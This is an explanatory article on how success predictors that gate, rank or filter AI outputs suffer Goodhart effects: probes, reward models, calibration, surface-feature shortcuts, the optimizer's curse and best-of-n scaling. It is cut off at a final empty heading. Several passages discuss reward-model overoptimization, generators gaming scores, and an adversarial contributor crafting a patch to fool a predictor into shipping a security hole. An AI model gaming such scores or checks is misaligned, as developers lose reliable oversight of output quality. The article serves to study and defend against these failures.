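# Goodhart effects when a predictor of success decides which AI outputs are used

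## What is a success predictor, and how does it come to decide which outputs are used?

A success predictor is any procedure that scores how likely an AI model's output is to be correct or good, either before or after the model produces it. Developers use these scores to decide which outputs to show users, which tasks the model should retry, and which outputs to use in training the next model. Scores used this way are subject to Goodhart's law, an observation from monetary economics that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people use it to guide decisions.

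For example, a coding assistant might repair bugs in a company's software. A language model, the *generator*, writes a patch, which is a proposed change to the code. A success predictor reads the patch and gives it a *score* between 0 and 1. A rule called a *gate* ships the patch if the score is at least 0.9; otherwise nobody sees it. The gate uses only the score, which is separate from the patch's *true success*, meaning whether it fixes the bug without breaking anything else.

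Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant writes 1,000 patches, 400 of them correct, and the gate accepts 240 of the correct ones and 18 of the wrong ones. The *acceptance rate* is 258 in 1,000, or 26%. The 18 wrong patches that ship are *false accepts*. The *precision* is the share of accepted patches that are truly correct, here 240 out of 258, or 93%. The gate also rejects 160 correct patches. A lower threshold would accept some of those, along with more wrong ones.

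*Calibration* means that the scores match observed frequencies on some stated set of cases. For example, about 70% of the patches that score about 0.7 turn out correct, and the same holds for every other score. With a calibrated predictor, a gate at 0.9 should give a precision of at least 90%, since every patch it accepts has at least that chance of being right. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) applies such thresholds to code revisions and measures the precision of what survives separately from calibration. Separate measurement is sensible because calibration measures usually average over all outputs, so an error confined to the few above the threshold barely changes the average. A predictor can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for selection, as when it gives all of the 1,000 patches a score of 0.4 and so cannot tell them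 apart.

The usual measure of how well a predictor separates correct patches from incorrect ones is *AUROC*, the chance that a random correct patch scores above a random incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged, even though the gate at 0.9 would then accept nothing. An AUROC computed over patches for many bugs can also look good merely because the predictor separates easy bugs from hard ones, which doesn't help in choosing among eight patches for the same bug.

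Google has built a system close to this assistant, with one predictor before the repair attempt and another after it. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that reads only the bug report and estimates whether a repair attempt would succeed. If the estimate is below 0.5, the repair agent does not start. Finished patches go through builds and tests, then to another language model, which writes down what a correct fix would have to do and judges the patch against that description. On 174 bugs reported by people, 11% of unfiltered attempts succeeded. At the strictest setting 53% did, but only 12 bugs still had a patch. That setting accepts roughly the top tenth of patches by score instead of using a fixed cutoff such as 0.9. A percentile keeps the acceptance rate steady when all scores drift up or down, but it also lets some patches through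 when the whole batch is poor.

In that experiment, "succeeded" means that the patch passed a test withheld from the agent. Every experiment on success predictors needs a stand-in like this for true success, and some stand-ins are much better than others.

### Kinds of predictor

Predictors differ mainly in what they read. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses probes that read the activations before the model starts writing its answer. Each probe takes the activations at one layer and one position near the end of the prompt, and is fitted to earlier questions that the model had passed or failed. The prediction takes very little compute because the model doesn't have to generate an answer first. The paper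 uses these predictions to send each question to a suitable model from a pool, which on one set of mathematics problems matched the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. A probe can also read the activations after the model has written its answer. This gives it more information, but the compute needed to generate the answer has already been used.

A *reward model* is a separate model that developers train to score outputs, usually from human preferences. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) describes it as a quick substitute for careful human checks of qualities such as helpfulness. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model for coding agents. Their critic uses the log of an agent's work to predict whether the code will remain in the version that the project finally adopts. They had that outcome for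 only about 4% of some 150,000 stretches of work, so they also trained the critic to predict 24 features visible in the log, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated user.

Developers can also prompt a general language model to act as judge, as Google does for finished patches. This needs no training, but some developers train the judge anyway. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a model specifically to judge coding agents' runs, which still recognises only 64% of the failed runs.

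A limited set of unit tests, small programs that check whether code behaves as expected, is also only a predictor of success. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' fixes for slow software and found that the tests merged with them mostly pass on the unfixed code too, so passing them is not evidence that the software got faster. Even a test that does reproduce the bug can miss other problems. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that some patches for data races, where two parts of a program touch the same memory at once, pass because they add a lock, which removes the race but may slow the rest of the program more than a Google developer would accept.

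The developer can also ask the generator how sure it is and use the number it gives as the predictor. A variant uses the probability that a model assigns to a particular word instead. Google's first predictor works like this, with "success" and "failure" as the two permitted answers. Cambronero and colleagues point out that this probability doesn't need to be calibrated for their purpose, as long as more fixable bugs get higher scores. That is true for ranking, but to turn the ranking into a decision, they still had to find a workable threshold on a separate set of bugs.

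### From a score to a decision

One predictor can do several jobs. Wang and colleagues used their critic to pick the best of eight attempts at a task, to accept an attempt if it scored above 0.5 and otherwise try again, and to choose training data. These jobs differ in *selection pressure*, which is how far selection moves the delivered outputs from what the generator would produce without it. The standard measure is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when selection changes nothing, and is given here in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

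For a gate, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the acceptance rate. In *best-of-n*, the system draws n outputs for one prompt and returns the one with the highest score. OpenAI gives the KL divergence for this method as log n − (n − 1)/n. The table lists the common uses, roughly from weak pressure to strong.

| Use | What the score decides | Selection pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Which model gets the question | With two models, at most 0.7 nats compared with a random choice |
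| Abstain | Whether the user gets this output or none | 1.4 nats at the example's acceptance rate of 26% |
| Retry | Whether the generator tries again, until an output passes | Same formula, applied bug by bug, so higher on bugs where little passes |
| Best-of-n | Which of n outputs the user gets | 1.2 nats for n = 8, 3.2 for n = 64 |
| Filter training data | Which outputs the next model learns from | Minus the log of the share kept, with effects on everything the next model writes |
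| Reward | What training pushes the generator to produce | No fixed ceiling; about 10 nats in some of OpenAI's work |

The settings matter as much as the type of use. A gate that accepts one patch in a thousand applies 6.9 nats, far more than best-of-64. When Wang and colleagues filtered training data, they kept about 3,700 stretches of work out of roughly 150,000, which comes to 3.7 nats. (The model they trained on the selection solved 239 of 500 benchmark tasks, against 233 for the untrained one, a difference that could easily be luck.)

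Compute restrains best-of-n, since each doubling of n doubles the compute needed and adds less than 0.7 nats. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator itself towards outputs that score well, has no such restraint. In settings such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically reach around 10 nats with it before true quality began to fall, and best-of-n would need an n of about 60,000 to match that. The comparison is loose, because the same number of nats does not bring the same improvement under both methods. But the methods do differ in kind, because training can bring out things the generator would practically never have written, while selection can only pick from what it already writes.

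### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The Reserve Bank of Australia, in a bibliography of its conference volumes, traces the first reference to Goodhart's law to a July 1975 conference in Sydney, in a paper by the British economist Charles Goodhart on UK monetary policy. Central banks had begun trying to control inflation by setting targets for the quantity of money. Each chose the definition of money that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the ones chosen as targets seemed to have broken down worst. Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a later account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he described this as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. The more familiar wording is Marilyn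 Strathern's from 1997, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms grouped under Goodhart's law. In its starting model, a regulator who cannot observe the goal observes a metric instead and permits whatever scores above a threshold.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs whenever the score is an imperfect measure of quality. If the score is true quality plus some random error, selecting for high scores also selects for upward errors. Some patches pass the 0.9 threshold only because the predictor overrated them. In this simple model, the accepted patches are still better on average than the rejected ones.

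In the *extremal* variant, selecting for high scores leads to outputs for which the old relationship between score and success no longer holds. A predictor developed on ten-line patches might give its highest scores to thousand-line rewrites, which nobody ever tested it on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers the extremal variant harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

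*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a feature that accompanies success but doesn't cause it. Suppose patches with tests score well because careful work tends to include tests. If the company then tells the assistant to attach tests to everything, more patches will pass the gate, but no more of them will be correct. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and selecting on its scores yields longer answers that are no better.

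In the *adversarial* variant, another party has its own aims. A contributor who wants a security hole in the product could write the patch so that the predictor gives it a score of 0.95. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* states that its work was not expected to capture this effect, since the models of 2022 were too weak to game the score deliberately, and warns that its results might not hold once models can.

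*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to this division because "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and the regressional variant is not what the original law was about. The second objection looks historically right. Goodhart's own account dwells on people changing their behaviour in response to a target, and he returned to that theme decades later. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, model a statistician who fits a predictor to unmanipulated data and publishes it, after which the people it scores alter their data at some cost to themselves. Other things being equal, they most alter the data that the predictor weights most heavily, and the predictions come out too high. A statistician who knows the costs can calculate the inflation in advance and correct for it. It would still be a mistake to drop the regressional case for a gate on AI outputs,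 because it occurs from the first day of use, even if neither the generator nor anyone else is gaming the predictor.

### What an accuracy figure refers to

The invented gate passed 60% of correct patches and 3% of wrong ones. If the assistant is now given harder bugs, so that only 100 of its 1,000 patches are correct, and the predictor and its two pass rates stay the same, the gate accepts 60 correct patches and 27 wrong ones. Precision drops from 93% to 69%, but the AUROC doesn't change if the score distributions for correct and wrong patches are each the same as before.

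The pass rates can also shift when the generator changes, even if the critic stays the same. One version of the critic by Wang and colleagues, trained only on outcomes, beat a random pick among four attempts by 7 points when the generator was Claude Sonnet 4.5, but did 8 points worse than random when it was Claude Opus 4.5.

A gate causes changes of this sort by itself. If the assistant retries whatever the gate rejects, its later attempts come disproportionately from hard bugs. If developers train the generator on what passes, it writes different patches. Even without retries or training, the gate ships only the patches its predictor rated highest, which are very different from the set used to measure AUROC. A predictor's measured accuracy depends on the outputs in the test as well as on the predictor, and using the predictor in a gate changes the outputs.

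## What do success predictors pick up on, and where are they wrong?

A predictor can score an answer higher because it is correct, or because it has features that correct answers usually share, such as responding to an easy question or ending with a neat final line. A gate that relies on these features lets through wrong answers that share them. Most of the evidence comes from probes, because researchers can compare a probe with a predictor that sees only the text.

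### How to build a probe

Lugoloobi and colleagues first collected outputs for questions with reference answers, drawn from several sets of mathematics problems and one set of programming problems. They sampled 5 answers per question from their largest generator and up to 50 from smaller ones. For mathematics, a program labelled each answer by comparing its final result with the reference. The probe can be trained to predict the share of a question's answers that are correct, or a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the most common of five answers is correct.

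Errors in the labels carry over into the probe. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, describes a set of grade-school mathematics answers limited to 224 tokens (words or pieces of words), of which only 61% counted as correct. With twice the limit, 94% of the answers that gave a readable result were correct. Many of the original labels reflected whether the model ran out of tokens, so a probe fitted to them would partly learn to predict that.

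Next, the researchers run each question through the generator and record its activations at one layer and one token near the end of the prompt, a list of often several thousand numbers. A regression then finds the weights that best turn these numbers into the label. If h is the list of activations for a question and y is its label, the probe's score is w·h + b, and the fit chooses w and b to minimise

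Σ (y − w·h − b)² + α‖w‖²

The second term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with more activations than training questions could fit its training set perfectly but predict poorly on new questions. For yes-or-no labels, the logistic regression loss replaces the squared error.

The researchers choose the layer, the token and α on a validation set, then test the finished probe once on questions not used for training or validation. The data has to be split by question. Kirin found that an earlier paper on the same model had reported inflated results because rows built from the same source item were in both the training and the test data.

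### How well probes predict success

On mathematics, the probes that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained mostly reached an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.85. For example, with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, the probe scored 0.84 at predicting whether a single answer would be right. A predictor that used only the words of the question scored 0.64, and one that used only the question's length scored 0.61. On programming problems, the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.91, but predictors that used only the words scored as high as 0.86.

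The probes did worse when the generator reasoned for longer. The researchers ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, at three levels of reasoning effort. From low to high effort, its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's average AUROC over three test sets fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe, a small neural network applied to the same activations, recovered part of the loss, scoring 0.76. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that the information is still present at high effort but harder to extract with a linear probe.

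The results for each test set make that conclusion doubtful.

| Test set | Linear, low effort | Linear, medium | Linear, high | Nonlinear, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (5,000 problems) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K, grade-school problems (1,319) | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| AIME 2025, a hard contest (30) | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

On MATH, the AUROC does not fall. Most of the drop comes from the 30 contest problems. At high effort the model got 28 of those right, so the AUROC there depends on where the probe happened to rank the two failures. The nonlinear probe's recovery also comes entirely from those two failures, since it did worse than the linear probe on the two larger sets.

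Even so, some of the fall is probably real. On 2,975 problems from the AMC, a school competition not included in the average, the linear probe's score fell from 0.79 to 0.69 as the model's success rate rose from 60% to 84%. A likely reason is that the activations track how hard a problem is for people much better than how likely the model is to solve it. Probes for human difficulty, measured from students' results on the same problems, had a rank correlation of at least 0.83 with the true values at every effort setting. For the model's own success rate, the correlation was 0.58 at low effort and 0.40 at high effort. With more reasoning, the model solves many problems that students find hard, so human difficulty becomes a worse predictor of where it will fail.

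Changing the questions can make a probe's predictions worse than changing the effort level does. At medium effort, a probe fitted to MATH scored 0.85 on MATH, while one fitted to GSM8K scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

Routing with these probes still saved about 70% on MATH. The router estimates each model's chance of success, subtracts a penalty for its cost, and picks the model with the highest result. It got 92.1% of the problems right for $12.56, while always using GPT-OSS-20B at high effort got 92.0% for $40.00. But always using medium effort would have got 91.4% for $11.78, so most of the saving comes from avoiding high effort, which adds only 0.6 percentage points. On GSM8K, the router did no better than always using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was slightly cheaper.

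### What happens in another language

When the language changes, a success predictor can still rank problems mostly correctly while its probabilities become inaccurate. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) translated 3,000 MATH problems into nine languages and kept all versions of a problem on the same side of the train-test split. One of the generators, Qwen3-4B, solved 72% of the test problems in English and 15% in Swahili.

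A probe fitted to Qwen3-4B's activations on English problems had an average AUROC of 0.729 when applied unchanged to the other nine languages, close to the 0.758 of probes trained in each language. Its calibration error, the average gap between predicted probability and observed success rate, was 0.125, compared with 0.031 for the probes trained in each language. The same score corresponded to different chances of success in different languages, so a gate with a threshold set on English would have a different precision in each.

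Routing suffers too, because the router compares scores from probes for different models, and each probe can be off by a different amount. Paganelli and colleagues found that a router with English-trained probes got 80.8% of answers right even when it ignored cost, compared with 85.9% for always using the strongest model. Rescaling each probe's scores on data from all ten languages, without changing their order, raised the router's accuracy to 85.0%. Training the probes on a mixture of the languages did better, getting 86.6% right at 13% lower cost than the strongest model, with no more training prompts than English alone. For Qwen3-4B's own probe, the mixture cut the calibration error to 0.043. The problems were all machine-translated mathematics, so the size of these effects could well differ elsewhere. The remedy also requires labelled examples from each language, which a developer may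 not have when users start writing in a new one.

### Features that anyone can see

In Kirin's study, a probe on a model's activations chose correct answers about as often as a selector that used only the answer's length and format. A looped model, which runs its layers several times for each token, answered each of a set of logic puzzles four times, and the probe chose one of the four based on the activations over each complete answer. On the 39 held-out puzzles with both right and wrong answers, the probe chose a right one 34 times, where random choice would average 23. The other selector, which used features such as whether the answer had a final-answer line and whether it had hit the token limit, chose a right one 35 times. The probe's score is therefore not good evidence that the activations reveal more about correctness than length and format do.

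The explanation is that 34 of the 39 groups had at least one answer with no readable result, and in 26 of those 34, every readable answer was right. Kirin then resampled until every puzzle had four readable answers. On the 32 puzzles that still had both right and wrong answers, the probe chose correctly 27 times, the surface selector 24 times and random choice about 21 times. The probe's lead of three puzzles over the surface selector is too small to settle whether the probe adds anything.

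Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a similar pattern when models wrote conclusions from logical premises. For a model with 4 billion parameters, ten features of the visible answer, covering its length, format and completeness, gave an AUROC of 0.947, while a probe on the model's activations gave 0.818. These models tend to fail by writing fragments and half-conclusions, which are easy to spot. Grading answers by whether they shared enough keywords with the reference made the problem worse. It passed 15.7% of answers, while strict grading by two strong language models passed only 5.5%. Keyword overlap depends partly on surface features, so a probe that detects those features will seem to predict correctness. The researchers found that this false signal persisted in tests on new kinds of problem.

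The problem extends beyond probes. *The Illusion of Progress*, a 2025 re-evaluation of methods for detecting false statements by language models, found that response length alone often matched or outperformed the elaborate detectors, because the false responses tended to be longer. A language model was used to label which responses were false.

*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) showed that a classifier with six surface features can separate many right answers from wrong ones in TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness. A predictor could therefore do well on that benchmark without any knowledge of the facts.

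Success predictors can also pick up on features of the question. In another of Kirin's experiments, a probe that read only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated any answer, reached an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens. On a second set of harder puzzles, Kirin compared the probe with a simple predictor that used facts about each puzzle, such as the depth of proof it needed. The probe scored 0.683 and the simple predictor 0.681. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) likewise found that activations improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt, which was within the noise. It also argues that we should expect little improvement because correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, and a model doesn't have to represent that relation.

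### Why a good test result can mislead

Suppose a predictor for the coding assistant looks only at whether a patch is tidy. Developers test it on 1,000 patches, again with invented numbers, of which 400 are correct and 600 are wrong. Of these, 360 of the correct patches and 30 of the wrong ones are tidy. The predictor scores every tidy patch 0.92 and every other patch 0.07.

The predictor's AUROC is 0.925. It is also almost perfectly calibrated, since 360 of the 390 tidy patches are correct (92%), as are 40 of the 610 others (7%). But it has no information beyond tidiness about whether a patch fixes the bug. The 30 tidy but wrong patches are only 3% of the test set, so they hardly affect the overall figures, but a gate at 0.9 accepts all of them. Raising the threshold enough to reject them would also reject the correct tidy patches, because they have the same score.

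If the company switches to a generator that writes tidy code even when it misdiagnoses the bug, 300 of the 600 wrong patches might be tidy. The gate's precision would then fall from 92% to 55%, while the accepted patches would still score 0.92. Training the generator on the gate's decisions could have the same effect.

An ordinary held-out test will not reveal this weakness, because a random split puts the same shortcut in both the training and test data. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes this point in a study of fake-news and sarcasm detectors. It recommends also testing on a separately collected dataset and checking how much accuracy depends on length. For the coding assistant, the most useful check would be to compare correct and wrong patches that are equally tidy. The predictor's AUROC on those patches would be 0.5.

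### When activations do add information

Some probes pass checks for length bias. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared a critic that uses a model's internal states with an external judge, and divided the outputs into four bands by length. The critic's AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980, and it beat the judge in every band, so a preference for short or long outputs can't explain its lead. Its AUROC fell to 0.865 on the longest tenth of outputs, but that group had only 31 cases.

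A probe's advantage depends heavily on the text classifier it is compared with. In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) predicted, before a model began its step-by-step reasoning, whether that reasoning would succeed. On data with equal numbers of successes and failures, their probes were right 60% to 76% of the time, and BERT, an older text classifier, was right 54% to 69% of the time. The probe was more accurate on all six combinations of model and dataset. But when Kirin fine-tuned DeBERTa, a stronger text classifier, on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, it did about as well as the probe.

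*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) offers some of the better evidence on choosing among answers to the same question. Its predictor reads the generator's activations at the end of each reasoning step. Given eight answers to each GSM8K problem, it picked a correct one for 86% to 87% of problems, against 82% for a predictor of similar size that reads the text. When comparing answers to the same problem, where recognizing hard problems doesn't help, its AUROC was 0.69 to 0.72, while the text predictor's was 0.52, close to chance. But the text predictor is a weak baseline, with about 2.6 million parameters and no previous training on language. A text-based reward model with 7 billion parameters did better than the activation predictor on the hardest problems, though it used far more compute.

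Li and Zhu also found that how well a predictor works depends on which part of the model's output it reads. When Qwen3-4B thought at length before answering, reading the whole process gave an AUROC within each problem of 0.67, while reading only the answer after the thinking gave 0.88. They suggest that activations during the thinking reflect ideas that the model later abandons. This fits with the trouble probes have predicting success from the prompt when a model is about to reason at length, since much of what decides the outcome hasn't happened yet.

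Kirin's probe on early reasoning was also somewhat useful for comparing answers to the same puzzle. In 74% of 73 held-out pairs, it scored the right answer higher than the wrong one, but a simple predictor based on the words did so in 75%. The probe succeeded mostly when the wrong answer reached a conclusion first, and was close to guessing when the right answer did. It seems to have picked up signs of haste, which is another correlate of being wrong. A probe applied to almost the whole answer was more useful for deciding which answers to accept. At an acceptance rate of 70%, 92.6% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 88.4% using surface features alone.

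The difference between predicting from activations and predicting from text is largest when the answer is a single word. Villuri and colleagues asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, and the model said yes every time. A probe on its activations reached an AUROC of 0.964, compared with 0.759 for word overlap between premises and conclusion. Some of the probe's success came from the plausibility of the conclusions, since it still scored 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises. But on false conclusions made by swapping the roles in a true one, it scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, so it also detected something about the logic. The gap between the model's own probabilities for "yes" and "no" provided most of this information without a probe, with an AUROC of 0.887. For a model with 8 billion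 parameters, its AUROC was 0.980, almost the same as the probe's 0.989.

Even a probe that detects more than surface features may be detecting the model's opinion of its answer. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this on mathematics problems and questions about film actors. Four models each gave several answers per question, and Lu then asked them whether one selected right answer and one selected wrong answer were correct. A model's judgement usually agrees with the facts, so a probe could be tracking either. Lu therefore looked at cases where the model confidently rejected a right answer or confidently endorsed a wrong one.

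Lu fitted a simple probe to correctness labels in one subject, then tested it in the other on wrong answers the model endorsed and right answers it rejected. The probe tended to score the wrong answers higher. This happened for all four models, whichever subject the probe was fitted on. Lu selected these conflicts on purpose and doesn't estimate how common they are. But a gate that used this kind of probe would be most likely to let through the mistakes that the generator endorses, and having the generator check the accepted answers would do little to catch them.

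## Why do the highest-scored outputs disappoint, and when does harder selection make things worse?

The regressional variant of Goodhart's law affects even a predictor that relies on no shortcut, and a simple model shows how much such a predictor overrates its top choices. Suppose that each patch for a bug has a true value V and a score S = V + X, where X is noise independent of V. V and X both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the noise raises a given patch's score as often as it lowers it. (The score here can be any number, as with most reward models, instead of a probability.)

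If a patch scores 3, how good should we expect it to be? V and X have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each accounts for half of it. The expected true value is therefore 1.5, and in general

E[V | S] = S/2

If the noise has variance σ² instead of 1, the standard formula for normal variables gives S/(1 + σ²), so noisier scores need a larger discount.

In best-of-16, the winner scores 2.50 on average, because the largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77 and the scores have a standard deviation of √2 (the variances of V and X add). Its true value averages half that, 1.25. With n = 100, the winner's score averages 3.55 and its true value 1.77. The gap between score and true value grows from 1.25 to 1.77, but the true value also grows, and in this model it keeps growing however large n gets. A perfect predictor would pick patches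 with average true values of 1.77 and 2.51, so the noise reduces the possible gain by about 30% at either n.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the analyst should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate. For three equally good options whose estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1, this expected disappointment is 0.85. It falls to 0.54 if the true values lie 1 apart and to 0.07 if they lie 3 apart. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, because a simulation error had made the original ones too small (for example, 0.22 instead of 0.54). The disappointment is largest when the options are equally good, in which case the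 analyst loses nothing by picking one over another.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the naive estimate of a decision's value is too optimistic, but the decision itself is not bad. In the model above, the highest-scored patch is still the best bet. But the score can mislead a developer who also uses it to decide whether the best of 16 patches is good enough to ship, or to report how good the shipped patches are. A measurement not used in the selection, such as a test withheld from both the generator and the predictor, doesn't have this bias.

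### Why calibration is only a partial cure

Suppose the developers replace each score with the expected true value given that score, which here means halving it. The best of 16 now scores 1.25 on average and is worth 1.25 on average, so the gap disappears. This works because the 16 patches are independent draws, so the 15 losing scores carry no information about the winner's true value, and its expected value is the same as if it had been the only patch. The same argument applies to probabilities. If outputs that score 0.9 are right 90% of the time, they are still right 90% of the time after outscoring 15 others, provided the outputs are independent draws from the population on which the 90% figure holds.

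Halving the scores doesn't change their order, so the developers still ship the same patches. Calibration changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others. A patch to familiar code might score 2.0 with a noise variance of 0.25, and a patch to unfamiliar code might score 2.5 with a noise variance of 1. Their expected true values are 1.6 and 1.25, so the patch with the lower raw score is the better choice.

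The condition about the population is hard to meet, because developers usually calibrate on outputs for many prompts and then select among outputs for one. Suppose a patch's true value is the sum of a part that depends on the bug, with variance 3, and a part that differs between patches for the same bug, with variance 1. The noise still has variance 1. Over all patches for all bugs, true value accounts for 4 of the total variance of 5, so the calibrated estimate is 0.8 times the score. But among 16 patches for the same bug, true value and noise each have variance 1, as in the original example. Averaged over bugs, the winner has a raw score of 2.50, a calibrated estimate of 2.00, and a true value of only 1.25. The predictor is perfectly calibrated over all patches, yet it overrates the selected ones by an average of 0.75. The losing scores are informative in this case, because if all 15 are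 high, the bug is probably easy, and that explains much of the winner's score.

Changing the generator has a similar effect. If the new generator's patches differ less in quality, with a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, the developers should multiply scores by 0.2 instead of 0.5. If they keep using 0.5, they will estimate the best of 16 at 0.99 when its true value is 0.39. Mudd and colleagues (2025) address this overestimation in online experiments, where a company uses the same data to choose a product change and to measure its benefit. They find that the bias grows with the noise and the selection threshold. Their correction also shrinks the estimates, but they designed it to depend less on the analyst's prior assumptions about the population.

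Calibration data is also scarce among the highest scores, where it matters most. With n = 100, nearly two thirds of the winners come from the top 1% of scores, but a calibration set of 1,000 outputs has only ten there. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes auditing calibration in this upper tail before deployment, as a warning sign for best-of-n. The audit still requires independent checks of which outputs are correct.

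### When wrong outputs have the highest scores

In the model above, harder selection always helps because good and bad patches get the same amount of noise. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) drops that assumption and considers tasks where each output is either correct or wrong. Best-of-n then succeeds only if the highest-scored correct output outscores the highest-scored wrong one, so the result depends on the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and wrong outputs.

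Let the scores of correct outputs be normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong outputs normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. The highest of m draws from a normal distribution is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln m). For small m, the mean decides which group is ahead. But the square root keeps growing with m, so in the long run the group with the larger spread wins, whatever the means. If correct outputs have the higher mean and wrong ones the larger spread,

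μ_c > μ_w and σ_w > σ_c

then best-of-n first improves as n grows and later gets worse, with success eventually falling towards zero.

To find roughly where this happens, Yano and colleagues set the two top scores equal, ignoring how many of the n outputs are correct:

μ_c + σ_c √(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w √(2 ln n)

Solving for n gives

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8 for correct outputs, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.2 for wrong ones, n* is about 23. If the standard deviation for wrong outputs is 1.0 instead, n* is about 268,000, far more outputs than anyone would normally draw for one bug.

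The AUROC, measured on outputs for the same prompt, is almost the same in both cases: 0.76 where n* is 23 and 0.78 where n* is 268,000. It does determine whether best-of-2 beats a single output, because when one output is correct and the other is wrong, success depends on which scores higher. An AUROC above 0.5 therefore guarantees that drawing a second output helps, but it doesn't show whether drawing a hundredth would.

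Yano and colleagues describe n* as a leading-order crossover scale, which is not the exact best n. The case with n* = 23 shows the difference. Suppose half of the generator's outputs are correct. An output that scores 2 is then correct with probability 73%, but this falls to 60% at a score of 3, 26% at 4 and 3% at 5. The probability is highest at a score of 1.8. Best-of-n succeeds most often when its winners mostly score near that peak, and further draws push the winners past it. The success rates, calculated numerically, are approximately as follows.

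| n | 1 | 2 | 8 | 32 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected output is correct | 50% | 63% | 70% | 65% | 51% | 35% |

The best n is about 8, a third of n*, and best-of-n remains better than a single random output until somewhat past n = 200. In Yano and colleagues' own simulations, n* agreed well with the best n. n* is probably accurate enough to show whether the best n is in the tens or the hundreds of thousands, but not to choose between 8 and 23.

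The value of n* is also very sensitive to the measured spreads. Suppose the true standard deviation for wrong outputs is 1.0 and a developer estimates it from 100 wrong outputs, with a standard error of about 0.07. An estimate one standard error too high lowers n* from 268,000 to about 950, and an estimate one standard error too low raises it to about 7 trillion.

Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs in mathematics and programming. Correct answers had the higher average score in 89% of cases, and wrong answers often had the larger variance. They take these results as evidence that the harmful pattern may be common. This evidence is weaker than it seems because variance reflects both ends of a distribution. Wrong answers include fragments and nonsense with very low scores, which increase the variance but never win a best-of-n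 selection. Determining whether wrong answers will win requires looking at the upper tail itself.

Even when harder selection helps, it helps less than one might expect from the chance that at least one output is correct. A perfect selector fails only if none of the n outputs is correct. For the coding assistant, which gets 40% of its patches right, the probability of that with 16 patches would be 0.6¹⁶, or about 0.03%, if every bug were equally hard. A perfect selector's failure probability shrinks exponentially in n. Yano and colleagues show that with an imperfect predictor and normally distributed scores, the failure probability typically shrinks only as a power of n, even if the scores of correct outputs have the larger spread.

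In an in-between case, more draws eventually make no difference. The invented predictor that looked only at tidiness gave all tidy patches the same score, and 92% of those patches were correct. If the same proportions held for a single bug, best-of-n would pick at random among the tidy patches. Its success rate would approach 92% once n was large enough that at least one patch was likely to be tidy, and would stay there.

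### Does success turn only once?

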